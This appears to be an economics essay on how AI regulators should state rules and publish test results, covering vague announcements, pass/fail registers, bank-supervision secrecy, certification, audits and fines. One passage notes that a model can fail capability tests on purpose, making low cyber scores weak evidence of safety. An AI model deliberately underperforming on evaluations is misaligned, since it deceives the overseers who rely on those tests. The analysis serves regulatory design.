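In Grigoryan and Möller's example, an authority has two objects and must give one to Ann and the other to Bob. It announces only that its algorithm maximises the number of people who get their favourite. If Ann and Bob want different objects, each gets the one they want. If they want the same object, the announcement doesn't specify who gets it. They may both want the first object or both want the second, and either person could win in each case, so four mechanisms are consistent with the announcement. All four are strategy-proof. If Ann wants the first object but claims to want the second, she can only make herself more likely to get the second.

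Even with only two outcomes, not every vague announcement guarantees honesty. Take a single developer that may prefer either a pass or a fail, perhaps because a fail would release it from a contract it regrets. The regulator asks which it prefers. There are four possible rules: always pass, always fail, give the developer what it asks for, or give it the opposite. Only the last rewards lying, so an announcement guarantees the truth exactly when it rules out that rule, meaning that at least one of the two possible requests is certain to be granted. For example, the announcement "a developer that asks for a fail gets one, and a developer that asks for a pass may get either" is opaque but still guarantees honesty.

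Publishing only "pass" or "fail" isn't enough to qualify for this exception, because the theorem depends on the number of outcomes that matter to developers, not the number of labels in the public register. Heron's regulator publishes one of two words but chooses among three decisions. If it announces its rule vaguely and developers rank those decisions differently, the exception doesn't apply.

Publication can itself be part of the outcome. If a developer's customers would leave after seeing a score of 61, being allowed to release with that score published is a different outcome for the developer from being allowed to release with only a "pass" published. A regulator that announces exact pass marks but reserves the right to choose what to publish therefore still has an opaque rule. To disclose the full rule, it also has to tell developers in advance what it will publish.

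### Developers who all want to pass

In Grigoryan and Möller's model, a participant's private information is its ranking of the outcomes. But the most important private information Heron's developer has is Heron's test scores. The developer would want unrestricted release whatever the scores were, as would nearly all its competitors.

If every developer has the same ranking, richness fails and the theorem doesn't apply. A fully public rule doesn't guarantee truthful reports either, since a developer that knows the marks of 90 and 75 knows which false numbers to report. If the regulator can't check reports, only a rule that ignores them removes the incentive to lie, and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) points out that such a rule is useless for screening.

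The theorem is more useful when developers report what they want or what they can accept. A regulator might ask whether a company would prefer a delay or a costly safeguard, or how long it could let officials examine a model before release. A company that already planned to release its model in stages loses little from the 30 days of government access in the American order. One that is racing a competitor could lose a great deal. Such companies rank the options differently, and a vague rule can make it profitable for them to misstate their rankings.

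A vague rule can also make a company hesitate to report a serious jailbreak. But the company hesitates because of the consequences of disclosure, and a clear rule that every such discovery leads to a suspension would deter it just as much.

### Inferring the rule from past verdicts

Publishing only pass/fail results matters to this argument when developers have to learn the rule from earlier cases. Suppose a regulator has announced only that models need "adequate safeguards", and has judged three models so far. The first refused 92 plain and 78 disguised requests and got unrestricted release. The second, Heron, refused 83 and 61 and got release with monthly figures. The third refused 74 and 58 and couldn't go on sale. If the regulator publishes all this, the developer of a model that scores 85 and 63 can guess that it will get the same treatment as Heron. If the register contains only "pass,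 pass, fail", the developer can't tell that the regulator has already judged a model with similar scores.

In the model's terms, a detailed precedent shrinks the set of outcomes that a developer should regard as possible, as long as the regulator follows its precedents. But it doesn't restore the guarantee of truthful reports. Two whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can combine in 10,201 ways, and three cases settle only three of them. Even a regulator that published every detail for years would leave some combinations open, and under the theorem a single open combination is enough to break the guarantee.

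Detailed results therefore help developers guess the rule more accurately, but they can't replace a stated rule. A regulator that states its rule in full can guarantee truthful reports even if it publishes only coarse results. Coarse results do the most harm when the rule is vague and developers have only precedents to go by. Chinese companies seem to face something like this, since one that failed for unclear reasons had to ask its peers what to change.

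### How likely is the unfavourable reading?

Grigoryan and Möller treat every mechanism that fits the announcement as possible, however unlikely it is. Birch might instead consider how likely each one is. Suppose Birch would make $10 million from S, $6 million from U and nothing from D. An honest report gets it U for certain. If it reports Alder's ranking, it gets S with probability *p* and D otherwise, for an average of $10 million × *p*. Lying earns more on average only if *p* is above 0.6. If Birch thinks that the regulator usually delays in doubtful cases, it will tell the truth even though the announcement doesn't guarantee truthful reports.

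Models of *limited commitment* are meant to predict what the regulator would do. They assume that the designer of a mechanism can't bind itself to every later choice, so participants expect it to act in its own interest once it has their reports. Doval and Skreta's *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) provides a general method for such problems. It keeps the usual requirements that participants be willing to take part and to tell the truth, and adds that each decision must be the one the designer would want to make after learning what the mechanism has revealed. The design therefore has to include how much the designer learns.

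In the Alder and Birch example, this approach can lead to either answer. If the regulator worries most about an accident, it will choose D for a developer with Alder's ranking, and both companies can safely be honest. If it is under pressure to bring models to market, it will choose S, and Birch does better by lying. Grigoryan and Möller deliberately leave out the regulator's preferences, so their result doesn't depend on which description is right.

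Developers sometimes have less reason to be honest when they can predict what the regulator will do. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) explains why a developer could discount a regulator's announcement that it "may check" reports. An uninformed regulator that expects every report to be truthful has no reason to pay for a check afterwards. A developer that realizes this expects no check, so it has less reason to be truthful. In the model, the government solves this problem by committing in advance to check with a fixed probability, whatever the report contains.

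*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies what a designer loses by committing to only part of a rule. Any payoff the designer could get with full commitment is also available in some equilibrium with partial commitment. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.) But partial commitment generally can't guarantee that payoff, because participants may expect different things of each other and settle into a different equilibrium.

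One reason to assume the worst case is that developers often have poor evidence about what a regulator will do. For example, a developer that had relied on the text of the American order wouldn't have expected the suspension in June. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, also defend worst-case analysis as a way to find mechanisms that keep working outside the setting they were designed for. Their uncertainty is about what participants know, whereas Birch's is about the rule.

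The worst-case standard suits a regulator that wants to promise every developer that honesty can't hurt it, but it is a poor way to predict how many developers will lie. If all but a few of the possible rules reward honesty, and developers know that the others are unlikely, there may be very few false reports, but the case still counts as a failure under the theorem.

### Ambiguity on purpose

A stronger challenge is the finding that a seller can use ambiguity to make people more honest. In *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2012) consider a seller with one object and a buyer who values it at 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities of a quarter, a quarter and a half. With an ordinary price, the seller does best by charging 4, selling half the time and earning 2 on average.

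The seller now writes two price lists, shows both to the buyer, and commits to one without saying which. The buyer then reports a value.

| Buyer's report | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sale | Sale at a price of 1 |
| 2 | Sale at a price of 1 | No sale |
| 4 | Sale at a price of 4 | Sale at a price of 4 |

A buyer who knew which list applied could gain by lying. One who values the object at 4 would report 2 under list A, pay 1 and gain 3, and would report 1 under list B. But the buyer doesn't know which list applies, and the model assumes that buyers judge each report by its worst possible result. The worst result of reporting 1 or 2 is a gain of zero, the same as the gain from honestly reporting 4, so by that standard lying is no better than honesty. The seller earns 2.25 on average with either list, so the buyer can't work out which one the seller would prefer. Cutting the price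 of 4 by a cent would make honesty strictly better for the buyer who values the object most.

This doesn't contradict Grigoryan and Möller's theorem. They ask whether every rule that fits the announcement would reward honesty if people knew it was in force, and neither price list would. Di Tillio and colleagues ask whether honesty is the best response to the announcement as a whole, and for a pessimistic buyer it is. If the two companies in the earlier example were pessimistic, they would also tell the truth, even though the announcement there fails Grigoryan and Möller's test. If Birch lies, the worst outcome is D, which it likes less than the U it gets by being honest. If Alder is honest, the worst outcome is D, which it prefers to U.

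Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why legislatures pass laws that leave officials and courts some discretion. If they are right, a phrase like "adequate safeguards" in a law could make developers more careful, because each would imagine the least favourable reading of its own report.

AI companies are probably not pessimistic enough for this to work. A buyer who thinks the two lists equally likely and cares about the average result would report 2 and gain 1.5 on average. Di Tillio and colleagues rely on experiments in which most people avoid bets with unknown odds, but those experiments tested individuals, while a developer has lawyers and often several models. Even a pessimistic buyer can flip a coin to decide between reporting 1 and 2, and gain 1.5 on average under either list. The seller can prevent this by making the buyer report directly, but it is harder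 to stop a company with two products from reporting 1 for one and 2 for the other. If the same list applies to both, exactly one of the reports leads to a sale at a price of 1, and the company gains 3 for certain.

The scheme also gets unwieldy as the number of possible values grows, because in the general solution a seller who faces *N* possible values may need *N* − 1 lists. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025), in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts*, address a similar problem in employment-style contracts, where the best ambiguous contract can be a large collection of ordinary ones. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The design of ambiguous mechanisms*, the published version of the earlier paper, add a class of ambiguous mechanisms that are easier to implement and still do better than the best unambiguous one.

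In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) uses the same kind of pessimism to solve a different problem. In a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, the highest bidder pays 6. Suppose the auctioneer isn't allowed to keep any money. Returning the 6 to the losers would give them a reason to bid up the price. Odahara gives the auctioneer two payment rules and a procedure that selects one after the bids are in. Under the first rule, the highest bidder pays 6 and each loser receives 3. Under the second, nobody pays or receives anything. A pessimistic highest bidder plans for the first rule and pessimistic losers plan for the second, so all three expect to pay what they would in an ordinary second-price auction, and bidding honestly remains their best strategy.

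Odahara acknowledges that the result is fragile. The second bidder could raise her bid from 6 to 8. Under the first rule she would receive 4 instead of 3, and under the second she would still receive nothing. The false bid does as well as the honest one in the worst case and better in the other, so a bidder who is even slightly less pessimistic might lie.

Odahara's conditions also separate planned ambiguity from ordinary vagueness. The auctioneer must fix the payment rules and the selection procedure before anyone bids. The procedure must not depend on the bids, neither the auctioneer nor the bidders may be able to steer it, and everyone must be able to check afterwards that the auctioneer followed it. A regulator that reads Heron's report and then decides what "adequate safeguards" means breaks nearly all of these conditions. Repeated use also threatens planned ambiguity, because participants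 can learn how often the procedure selects each rule. A regulator that repeatedly judges the same few large developers gives them many chances to learn this.

The classified American threshold comes closer to planned ambiguity than "adequate safeguards" does, because officials set it before a developer asks whether its model is covered. But developers haven't seen a list of possible thresholds, and they can't confirm that officials applied the same one to everyone. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that a seller could deposit its chosen rule with a disinterested third party. A regulator could do the same, or use a cryptographic proof to show that it followed its hidden rule.

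### A public rule doesn't require public reports

The case for a fully public rule doesn't extend to publishing everything else, including what each developer reported. *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, 2025) shows that letting participants see more of one another's behaviour can remove the incentive to be truthful, even when everyone knows the rule.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, Ann, who values the painting at 100, should bid 100 whatever the others do. Now suppose Bob sees her bid before making his own, and plans to bid 99 if she bids 100 but only 20 if she bids less. Ann wins with a bid of either 100 or 80, but she pays 99 in the first case and 20 in the second. Bob's plan looks spiteful, but strategy-proofness requires truthful bidding to be Ann's best choice against any behaviour, so the auction is no longer strategy-proof once Bob can see her bid.

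Ann still has a reason to be honest, but a weaker one. If Bob bids his own value, she can do no better than to bid hers, whatever the two values are. Economists call this an *ex-post equilibrium*. Ann can rely on it only if she trusts Bob to bid honestly, while in the sealed auction she didn't have to think about him.

Nagel and Saitto prove that the problem is common. Suppose telling the truth is the best strategy in some mechanism, whatever others do. If the designer keeps revealing more about earlier moves, truth-telling will eventually lose that status unless, when everything is visible, the worst result that could follow from the truth is at least as good as the best result that could follow from a lie. Many useful mechanisms can't meet this much stricter condition.

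Letting participants see more also has advantages. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee that people will work out their best strategy and use it. Nagel and Saitto cite experiments in which participants did better when they could see more, even though honesty was no longer best against every possible opponent. Participants who see more can also more easily notice when an authority breaks its own announced rule. *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026) studies this problem for matching systems. eBay's auctions compromise by showing the losing bids so far and hiding the current highest one. In Nagel and Saitto's model of such auctions, this reveals as much as possible while honest bidding still looks best to a bidder who assumes that rivals won't react to what they see.

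For AI regulators, the danger depends on whether one developer's report affects another's outcome. Under the fixed marks of 90 and 75 it doesn't, so rivals couldn't use Heron's published scores to change the decision about Heron. But suppose the regulator required every model's safeguards to match the best that any developer had reported that year. A rival that saw a high score from Heron could then file a higher one, true or false, and push Heron below the standard. To avoid that response, Heron's developer might prefer to report a lower score at first. If the regulator announced the same rule in full but published only "pass", the rival wouldn't know what score it had to beat.

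## The case that coarse results make developers more candid

Customers and investors, like rivals, can make a developer regret an honest report. Most companies worry about them more than about rivals, and bank supervisors have dealt with that worry for decades. American supervisors regularly examine every bank and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management and three other measures. They combine these into an overall rating but don't publish it. In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, Prescott (2008) argued that supervisors have good reason to keep such information secret, because publishing it would make it harder to collect.

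### The market as a second cost of honesty

*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains that a supervisor can't see everything that happens inside a bank, so it depends partly on what the bank tells it. A troubled bank that reports bad news has to deal with the supervisor's response and, if the supervisor publishes its findings, the market's response too. Healthy banks have little to fear from either, so publication mainly hurts weak banks, which are the ones the supervisor most needs the truth from. Prescott and Slivinski compare the supervisor to a television detective who won't name a source because the source would stop talking.

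Invented figures show how much the extra cost could matter. Suppose Heron's developer has found the disguise that works almost every time. If it tells the regulator, it must spend $10 million on repairs. If the public also finds out, it will lose $30 million in sales as well. If it hides the disguise and gets caught, it pays the costs it was trying to avoid plus a $30 million fine.

If the regulator keeps the discovery to itself, honesty costs the developer $10 million and getting caught costs $40 million, so honesty is cheaper on average if the detection probability is above 25 per cent. If the regulator publishes the discovery, honesty costs $40 million and getting caught costs $70 million, so the detection probability has to be above 57 per cent. A regulator that publishes must therefore spend more on checks or accept worse reports, as Prescott and Slivinski conclude.

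The regulator could also raise the fine. Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt recommend this in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They point out that in Prescott's analysis banks want to mislead supervisors even when the results are secret, so supervisors need penalties anyway. They also object that he leaves out the benefits of publication, and argue that if there are any, supervisors should publish the results and increase the penalties. In the example, a regulator that catches a quarter of false reports would need a fine of more than $120 million. The European Union could impose that on a large company, but California could not for a single violation.

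Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, describe two benefits of publication. Investors who can see a bank's risks will give it less money, and a bank that expects this takes fewer risks. Publication also puts pressure on supervisors, because outsiders can ask what they did about a weak bank. In the AI case, a customer who saw Heron's score of 61 could buy a competitor's model, and a journalist could ask why the regulator let Heron go on sale. Neither can do so if the register shows only "pass". Pass/fail publication might therefore make the developer's report more honest but the model less safe.

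How much to publish depends on what the tests are for. In 2009 the US government tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a worse recession, and it published the results. Prescott and Slivinski see no conflict with their argument, because those tests were meant to restore confidence, which secret results could not have done. Routine bank examinations are meant to protect taxpayers, who might have to cover a failed bank's deposits. Tests of AI models often have both purposes, because officials want to find hazards and also want the public to believe that somebody has looked for them.

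Pass/fail publication also gives developers less protection than Prescott argues for, since he defends keeping the whole rating secret. Heron's developer can report the disguise without losing sales if Heron will still pass. But if the disguise would turn a pass into a fail, the developer again risks its $30 million, and the public will see the worst result the regulator can publish. Pass/fail results therefore encourage candour mainly about hazards that won't change the verdict.

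### Good firms may publish anyway

A developer that passes with a poor score may not be able to keep that score private. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how voluntary disclosure by good firms can expose the rest, a process known as *unravelling*.

Suppose five models have passed, after refusing 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 of the disguised requests, and each developer can prove its score to customers. Customers who see five identical passes assume that each model scored about 75. This understates the scores of the developers with 85 and 95, so they publish them. Customers now assume that the three silent developers average 65, so the one with 75 publishes as well. The remaining two average 60, so the developer with 65 also publishes. The last developer says nothing, and customers can work out that it has the lowest score.

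*The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (Long, 2023) gives a general version for used cars whose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose certificates are free and buyers believe that a car without one has quality *v*. Sellers of cars better than *v* get a certificate, so the remaining cars lie between 0 and *v* and have an average quality of *v*/2. The buyers' belief is correct only if *v* = *v*/2, so *v* must be 0, and every seller except the one with the worst car gets a certificate.

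Prescott and Slivinski conclude that to keep its ratings secret, a supervisor must also stop banks from publishing them, and American law does this. An AI regulator that relied on coarse results for candour would need a similar ban. California's law instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments.

Unravelling may be less complete for AI models than for banks. The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that firms can prove what they disclose, and that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. In Long's model, a certificate fee of just 0.1 stops the process early, because sellers with cars below 0.2 don't buy one. AI developers can also choose which tests to talk about, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. A customer who sees good scores on five tests may not know that the developer ran a sixth.

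The regulator could speed up unravelling without publishing any scores, by sending each developer an official score and letting the developer quote it. The developers with the best scores could then prove their scores to customers. The protection a coarse result gives therefore depends on what developers may say about their results, as well as on what appears in the register.

### Publishing only who has reached a limit

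In some markets, publishing more would stop firms from reporting. Leitner (2012), in *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades*, studies firms that can secretly promise the same asset to several partners and then default. He shows that a central body can get firms to report their contracts voluntarily by limiting the contracts each firm may have and revealing only which firms have reached the limit.

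In an example that fits his model, a firm has $1 and ends up with $1.80 on average if it invests honestly. Partway through, its project will either produce 50 cents or need another 50 cents. The firm therefore signs a contract with a partner whose project will do the opposite, and whichever has the surplus covers the other's shortfall. An honest firm needs only one such contract.

A dishonest firm spends its dollar instead of investing it and signs several contracts. If it is owed money, it collects 50 cents from each partner, and if it owes money, it defaults on all of them. The two cases are equally likely, so each contract adds 25 cents on average. The firm gets $1.75 with three contracts, which is less than it would get honestly, but $2.00 with four, which makes cheating profitable.

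Leitner shows that the central body should set the limit at the highest number of contracts that doesn't make cheating worthwhile, which is three here. If one partner doesn't report its contract with a firm, the firm can still sign three reported contracts, for a total of four. It will then cheat, and the partner that didn't report will be one of its victims, so partners report to protect themselves. If the limit were two, a firm with one unreported contract could reach only three, and cheating still wouldn't be worthwhile. Partners could then safely leave their contracts unreported, and would do so to avoid the small cost of reporting.

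If the central body also revealed how many contracts each firm has, the reports would stop. Honest firms stop at one contract, so anyone who saw that a firm already had one and wanted another would suspect it of cheating and refuse to sign. No firm could then get more than one contract on the record. A firm with a hidden contract could therefore reach only two in total, which would make hiding safe.

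Leitner says he isn't modeling regulation, but he suggests a regulator may have to promise to keep banks' reports private to get them to report all their transactions voluntarily. His finding supports stating the rule in full and publishing only a coarse result, because in his model every firm knows the limit and only the counts are hidden.

Leitner's mechanism is hard to apply to AI because it relies on firms reporting on each other. A firm that hides its partner's contract risks its own money, while a developer that hides a jailbreak in its own model mostly puts other people at risk. The mechanism might work for companies that deal with a developer, such as cloud providers, but only if they would lose something by keeping quiet.

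### Attracting firms to voluntary tests

When testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid an awkward result by not taking the test. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that pass/fail results can leave the public better informed than exact scores, because more firms apply when results are pass/fail.

In the model, each firm knows its own quality, *q*, and applying for certification takes time and effort worth *c* to the firm. The certifier measures every applicant's quality perfectly and publishes a grade. Customers value each firm at its expected quality, given what they can see. A firm applies if its grade would raise that value by at least *c*. The certifier wants to minimise the public's remaining variance, the average squared gap between a firm's true quality and the public's estimate of it.

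Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and certification costs 0.4. With exact grades, a firm at the cutoff quality *x* does equally well whether or not it applies. If it applies, it gets *x* − 0.4. If it doesn't, customers value it at *x*/2, the average quality of the firms that stay away. These are equal when *x* is 0.8, so only firms above 0.8 apply. The public knows their quality exactly and estimates everyone else's at 0.4. The remaining variance is 0.8³/12, or about 0.043.

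If the certifier publishes only whether a firm is above 0.5, customers value a firm with a pass at 0.75 and a firm without one at 0.25. A pass therefore adds 0.5 to a firm's value and costs 0.4, so every firm above 0.5 applies. The remaining variance falls to 1/48, or about 0.021.

A firm with a quality of 0.6 would pay 0.4 for a pass/fail grade but not for an exact one. Exact grading would raise its value by only 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6, while pass/fail grading raises it by 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75.

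Exact grades do better than pass/fail results when the cost of applying, c, is below about 0.315. The remaining variance with exact grades is (2/3)*c³, which shrinks quickly as the cost falls, while the variance with pass/fail results stays at 1/48 for any cost up to 0.5.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider honours grading, in which middling firms get a plain pass and the best firms get exact grades. For uniform quality it beats both of the other schemes:

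| What the certifier publishes | Who applies at a cost of 0.4 | Remaining variance | Who applies at a cost of 0.2 | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact grades** | Firms above 0.8 | 0.043 | Firms above 0.4 | 0.0053 |
| **Pass mark of 0.5** | Firms above 0.5 | 0.021 | Firms above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| **Honours** | Firms above 0.4, with exact grades above 0.8 | 0.011 | Firms above 0.2, with exact grades above 0.4 | 0.0013 |

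They prove that the best scheme in their model is always either honours or pass/fail grading, never exact grading. If firms get steadily rarer as quality rises, pass/fail does best once the cost is above about 0.41. If high-quality firms are the most common, no firm applies for exact grading once the cost reaches one third, but some can still apply under pass/fail at costs of up to two thirds.

Environmental labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels they found did so. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy use and cost.

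But a government that can require developers to take a test doesn't have to attract them with a flattering grade. Under the model's assumptions, it should publish exact results, so the argument doesn't support pass/fail publication in China or the European Union, where testing is compulsory. When American officials considered replacing the figures on the EnergyGuide label with stars, they found that consumers learned most from the exact figures.

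The model fits the United States and Britain better, because developers there submit their AI systems for testing voluntarily. However, firms in the model accept the cost of testing because customers value a pass, and neither government awards one.

The model also assumes that a developer knows how well it will do. Heron's developer can't be sure what a government red team will find, and it may decline to be tested if a failure would appear on the register. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier doesn't publish failures, so the public can't tell firms that failed from firms that never applied. They note that publishing failures can matter when firms are unsure of their own quality. A voluntary programme that listed every "fail" could lose some of the developers that pass/fail grading is meant to attract.

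More participation doesn't necessarily mean more honesty. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier measures quality perfectly, so no firm in their model can lie. Suppose instead that the certifier believed whatever firms reported, and customers trusted its grades. With exact grades, every firm would claim a quality of 1. With pass/fail grades and a pass mark of 0.5, firms at or above the mark would have no reason to exaggerate, but any firm below it could claim 0.5, pay 0.4 to apply and gain 0.5 from the pass.

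### Certifiers that sell their verdicts

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the certifier's goal is to inform the public. In 1999 Alessandro Lizzeri studied a profit-seeking certifier and found that it earns the most by passing all but the very worst firms.

Suppose again that quality is uniform between 0 and 1. If almost every firm has a pass, customers assume that a firm without one has a quality close to 0. A pass raises their estimate to about 0.5, so the certifier can charge almost 0.5 and nearly every firm will pay. Long calculates that a certifier issuing exact grades would earn the most by charging 0.25. Only the top half of firms would pay, so its income would average 0.125 per firm in the market. The certifier can therefore earn almost four times as much by issuing passes that give customers almost no information.

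Long reaches a similar result with a certificate that shows a car's true quality one time in ten and a random number otherwise. Sellers would still pay 0.495 for it, and only those with the very worst cars would go without, because buyers would assume that a car without a certificate was worthless.

Private evaluators that rely on developers' fees could face the same temptation. If they publish only "pass", customers can't tell a demanding test from one that almost every model passes. Detailed results would at least show that models were passing with poor scores. But coarse results aren't always harmful when evaluators have a profit motive. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, find that credit-rating agencies use coarse ratings to maximise revenue, but that these ratings may also maximise the net benefit to society.

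### Evaluators with conflicts of interest

A regulator may also need candour from the outside experts it consults. Suppose it asks 20 of them whether Heron is safe to release. Some have worked for AI companies and lean towards "safe", while the others have worked for campaign groups and lean towards "unsafe". Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask what a regulator should publish about such leanings. Each expert's assessment is public and named. The regulator must choose in advance whether, once the assessments are in, it will publish nothing about the leanings, each expert's leaning, or only how many experts lean each way.

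In the model, each expert sees some evidence and wants to be known for good judgement once the truth comes out. Reporting against their own leaning hurts the expert privately, for example by annoying a sponsor. If the regulator publishes every expert's leaning and one with industry ties wrongly reports "safe", people blame the ties, and her reputation for judgement suffers less. She therefore has less reason to follow the evidence when it points to "unsafe".

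Keeping the experts' leanings secret removes the excuse, but it also makes the panel harder to interpret. Publishing only the number who lean each way removes much of the excuse and still lets the public compare the experts' reports with their leanings. If 12 experts lean towards "safe" and only nine report "safe", at least three must have reported against their leaning. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for given reporting behaviour, the public learns as much about the true answer from the count as from the full list of leanings.

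They then compare how much an expert's reputation gains from following evidence against her leaning. Compared with the full list, the gain is four times as large under secrecy and five times as large under the count. These ratios hold only for very large panels in which almost everyone follows their leaning. For some values of the model's parameters, only the count allows an equilibrium of the kind they study in which some experts follow contrary evidence. Even then, there is another equilibrium in which all experts follow their leanings.

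Developers differ from these experts in ways that matter to the result. The experts gain when events prove them right, while a developer gains from a favourable decision even if its model is dangerous, at least until something goes wrong. Everyone also knows which decision a developer wants, so a regulator can't hide the developer's leaning. The paper supports publishing the number of evaluators with industry ties instead of their names, but not reducing the findings about Heron to "pass", because the experts' assessments stay public in the setting it studies.

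## The case that checks and penalties matter more than publication

When every developer wants a pass and nobody checks the reports, only a rule that doesn't depend on the reports removes the reason to lie. Publishing less doesn't remove it. The regulator needs *verification*, meaning any check of a report against evidence the developer doesn't control, and a penalty for developers that fail the check.

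### What an unchecked report can decide

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor and a firm whose project has an uncertain return. Only the firm sees the return, unless it pays for an audit to show the investor. They agree beforehand which returns will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay the investor in each case.

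If the firm owed 60 after a return of 100 and 80 after a return of 150, with no audit in either case, it would report 100 when it had made 150 and keep the extra 20. Townsend proves that the firm must pay the same amount for all unaudited returns, or it will have a reason to misreport. When there is an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than that amount, or the firm would never ask for one. The best contract of this kind requires audits only when returns are low. It resembles ordinary debt, because the firm pays a fixed sum in good years and is audited when it can't pay that sum.

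An AI regulator can therefore base a decision on a developer's private information only where it checks that information. The investor audits bad news because it earns the firm a discount. But a developer gains from good news about its safeguards, so the regulator should check high scores and can usually believe low ones. Under the American order on cyber capabilities, the regulator should instead check claims that a model is too weak to be covered.

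Checking every favourable report may cost too much. Townsend shows that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest while sparing the investor and the firm the cost of most audits. If the penalty can be harsh enough, the chance of an audit can fall almost to zero. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), an official pays for each audit and sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. The official can't target liars directly because, as *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) points out, nobody knows who is lying before the audit.

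Fines aren't essential if an official can withhold something that candidates want. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an official with one prize, such as a research grant or a new hospital, and several candidates who all want it. The official can pay to learn a candidate's true merit but can't fine anyone. Without checks, every candidate would claim the highest possible merit. In the best scheme, the official chooses a favourite and a threshold in advance. If nobody else's claim exceeds the threshold, the favourite gets the prize without a check. Otherwise the official checks whoever claims the most, and awards the prize only if the claim is true. At most one check is needed to keep everyone honest, because a false claim could help a candidate only if it were the highest, and then the official would check it. This scheme would suit a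 government choosing one developer for a contract better than a regulator that can pass any number of models.

AI models also change after release, so the regulator has to decide when to check them again. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) starts from American transplant centres, which must update patients' test results on a schedule and may update them earlier. Centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority for a liver, but wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it. In the paper's model, someone who always wants the same decision from an official can run extra tests and disclose only the good results. If a fixed schedule would make that worthwhile, the official does best to request more evidence after favourable reports. On this reasoning, a regulator should be quicker to retest Heron after a pass than after a fail.

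### Documents and tests as proof

Sometimes the developer can supply the proof itself. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) study candidates for a prize who hold documents that prove facts about themselves. They show that, for a broad class of such problems, an official who draws sensible conclusions from whatever the candidates produce does as well as one who commits to a rule in advance. Candidates with strong evidence show it even without such a rule. The official could persuade weak candidates to reveal themselves only by giving them the prize more often, which would defeat the purpose.

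Unlike audits, documents can therefore work even if the regulator hasn't committed itself in advance. But if developers don't always have proof, the regulator can't tell a developer that ran a test and hid the result from one that never ran it. The regulator can solve this problem by making the test compulsory.

When claims can be only partly verified, the *revelation principle* can fail. Under this principle, anything a mechanism can achieve can also be achieved with everyone reporting truthfully. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, work out when the principle still holds if the statements people can make depend on what is true of them. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, adapt an example from Green and Laffont in which it fails.

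Suppose an AI model is of type A, B or C, and the tests can't fully separate them. An A can also pass for a B, a B for a C, and a C for an A. The regulator wants to approve only As and Bs. If it approves anything that passes for an A or a B, Cs will be approved by passing for As. If it approves only what passes for a B, it approves the As and Bs and rejects the Cs, but developers of As have to claim that their models are Bs. When checks are imperfect, the rule that produces the best decisions may therefore not reward honest reports.

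In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, people can also fail a test on purpose. A test can therefore confirm an ability but not the lack of one, because a good pianist can choose to play badly but a bad one can't play well. This matters little for Heron, whose developer wants to show that it refuses requests. It matters more under the American threshold, where a low score on a developer's own cyber tests is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

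### How often the regulator must catch a lie

Let *G* be what a false pass is worth to a developer that would otherwise fail, *p* the detection probability and *F* the fine. A developer that the regulator catches loses the pass and pays the fine. On average, lying earns it (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, while an honest fail earns it nothing. Honesty is therefore best when

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*).

If *G* is $200 million and *F* is $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation, *p* must exceed 99.5 per cent. The threshold falls to 50 per cent with a fine of $200 million and to 25 per cent with a fine of $600 million. A regulator that catches one lie in ten would need a fine of $1.8 billion. The thresholds for Heron's hidden disguise in the previous section came from the same formula.

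The timing of the check also matters. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that an official who checks before a decision can withhold the whole prize, but one who checks afterwards may have only limited power to punish. Suppose a developer has already earned half of *G*, or $100 million, when the regulator catches it lying, and keeps that money. With a fine of $200 million, the detection probability needed to deter lying rises from 50 to 67 per cent. With a fine of $1 million, even a developer certain to be caught would lie, because it would keep $100 million and pay $1 million.

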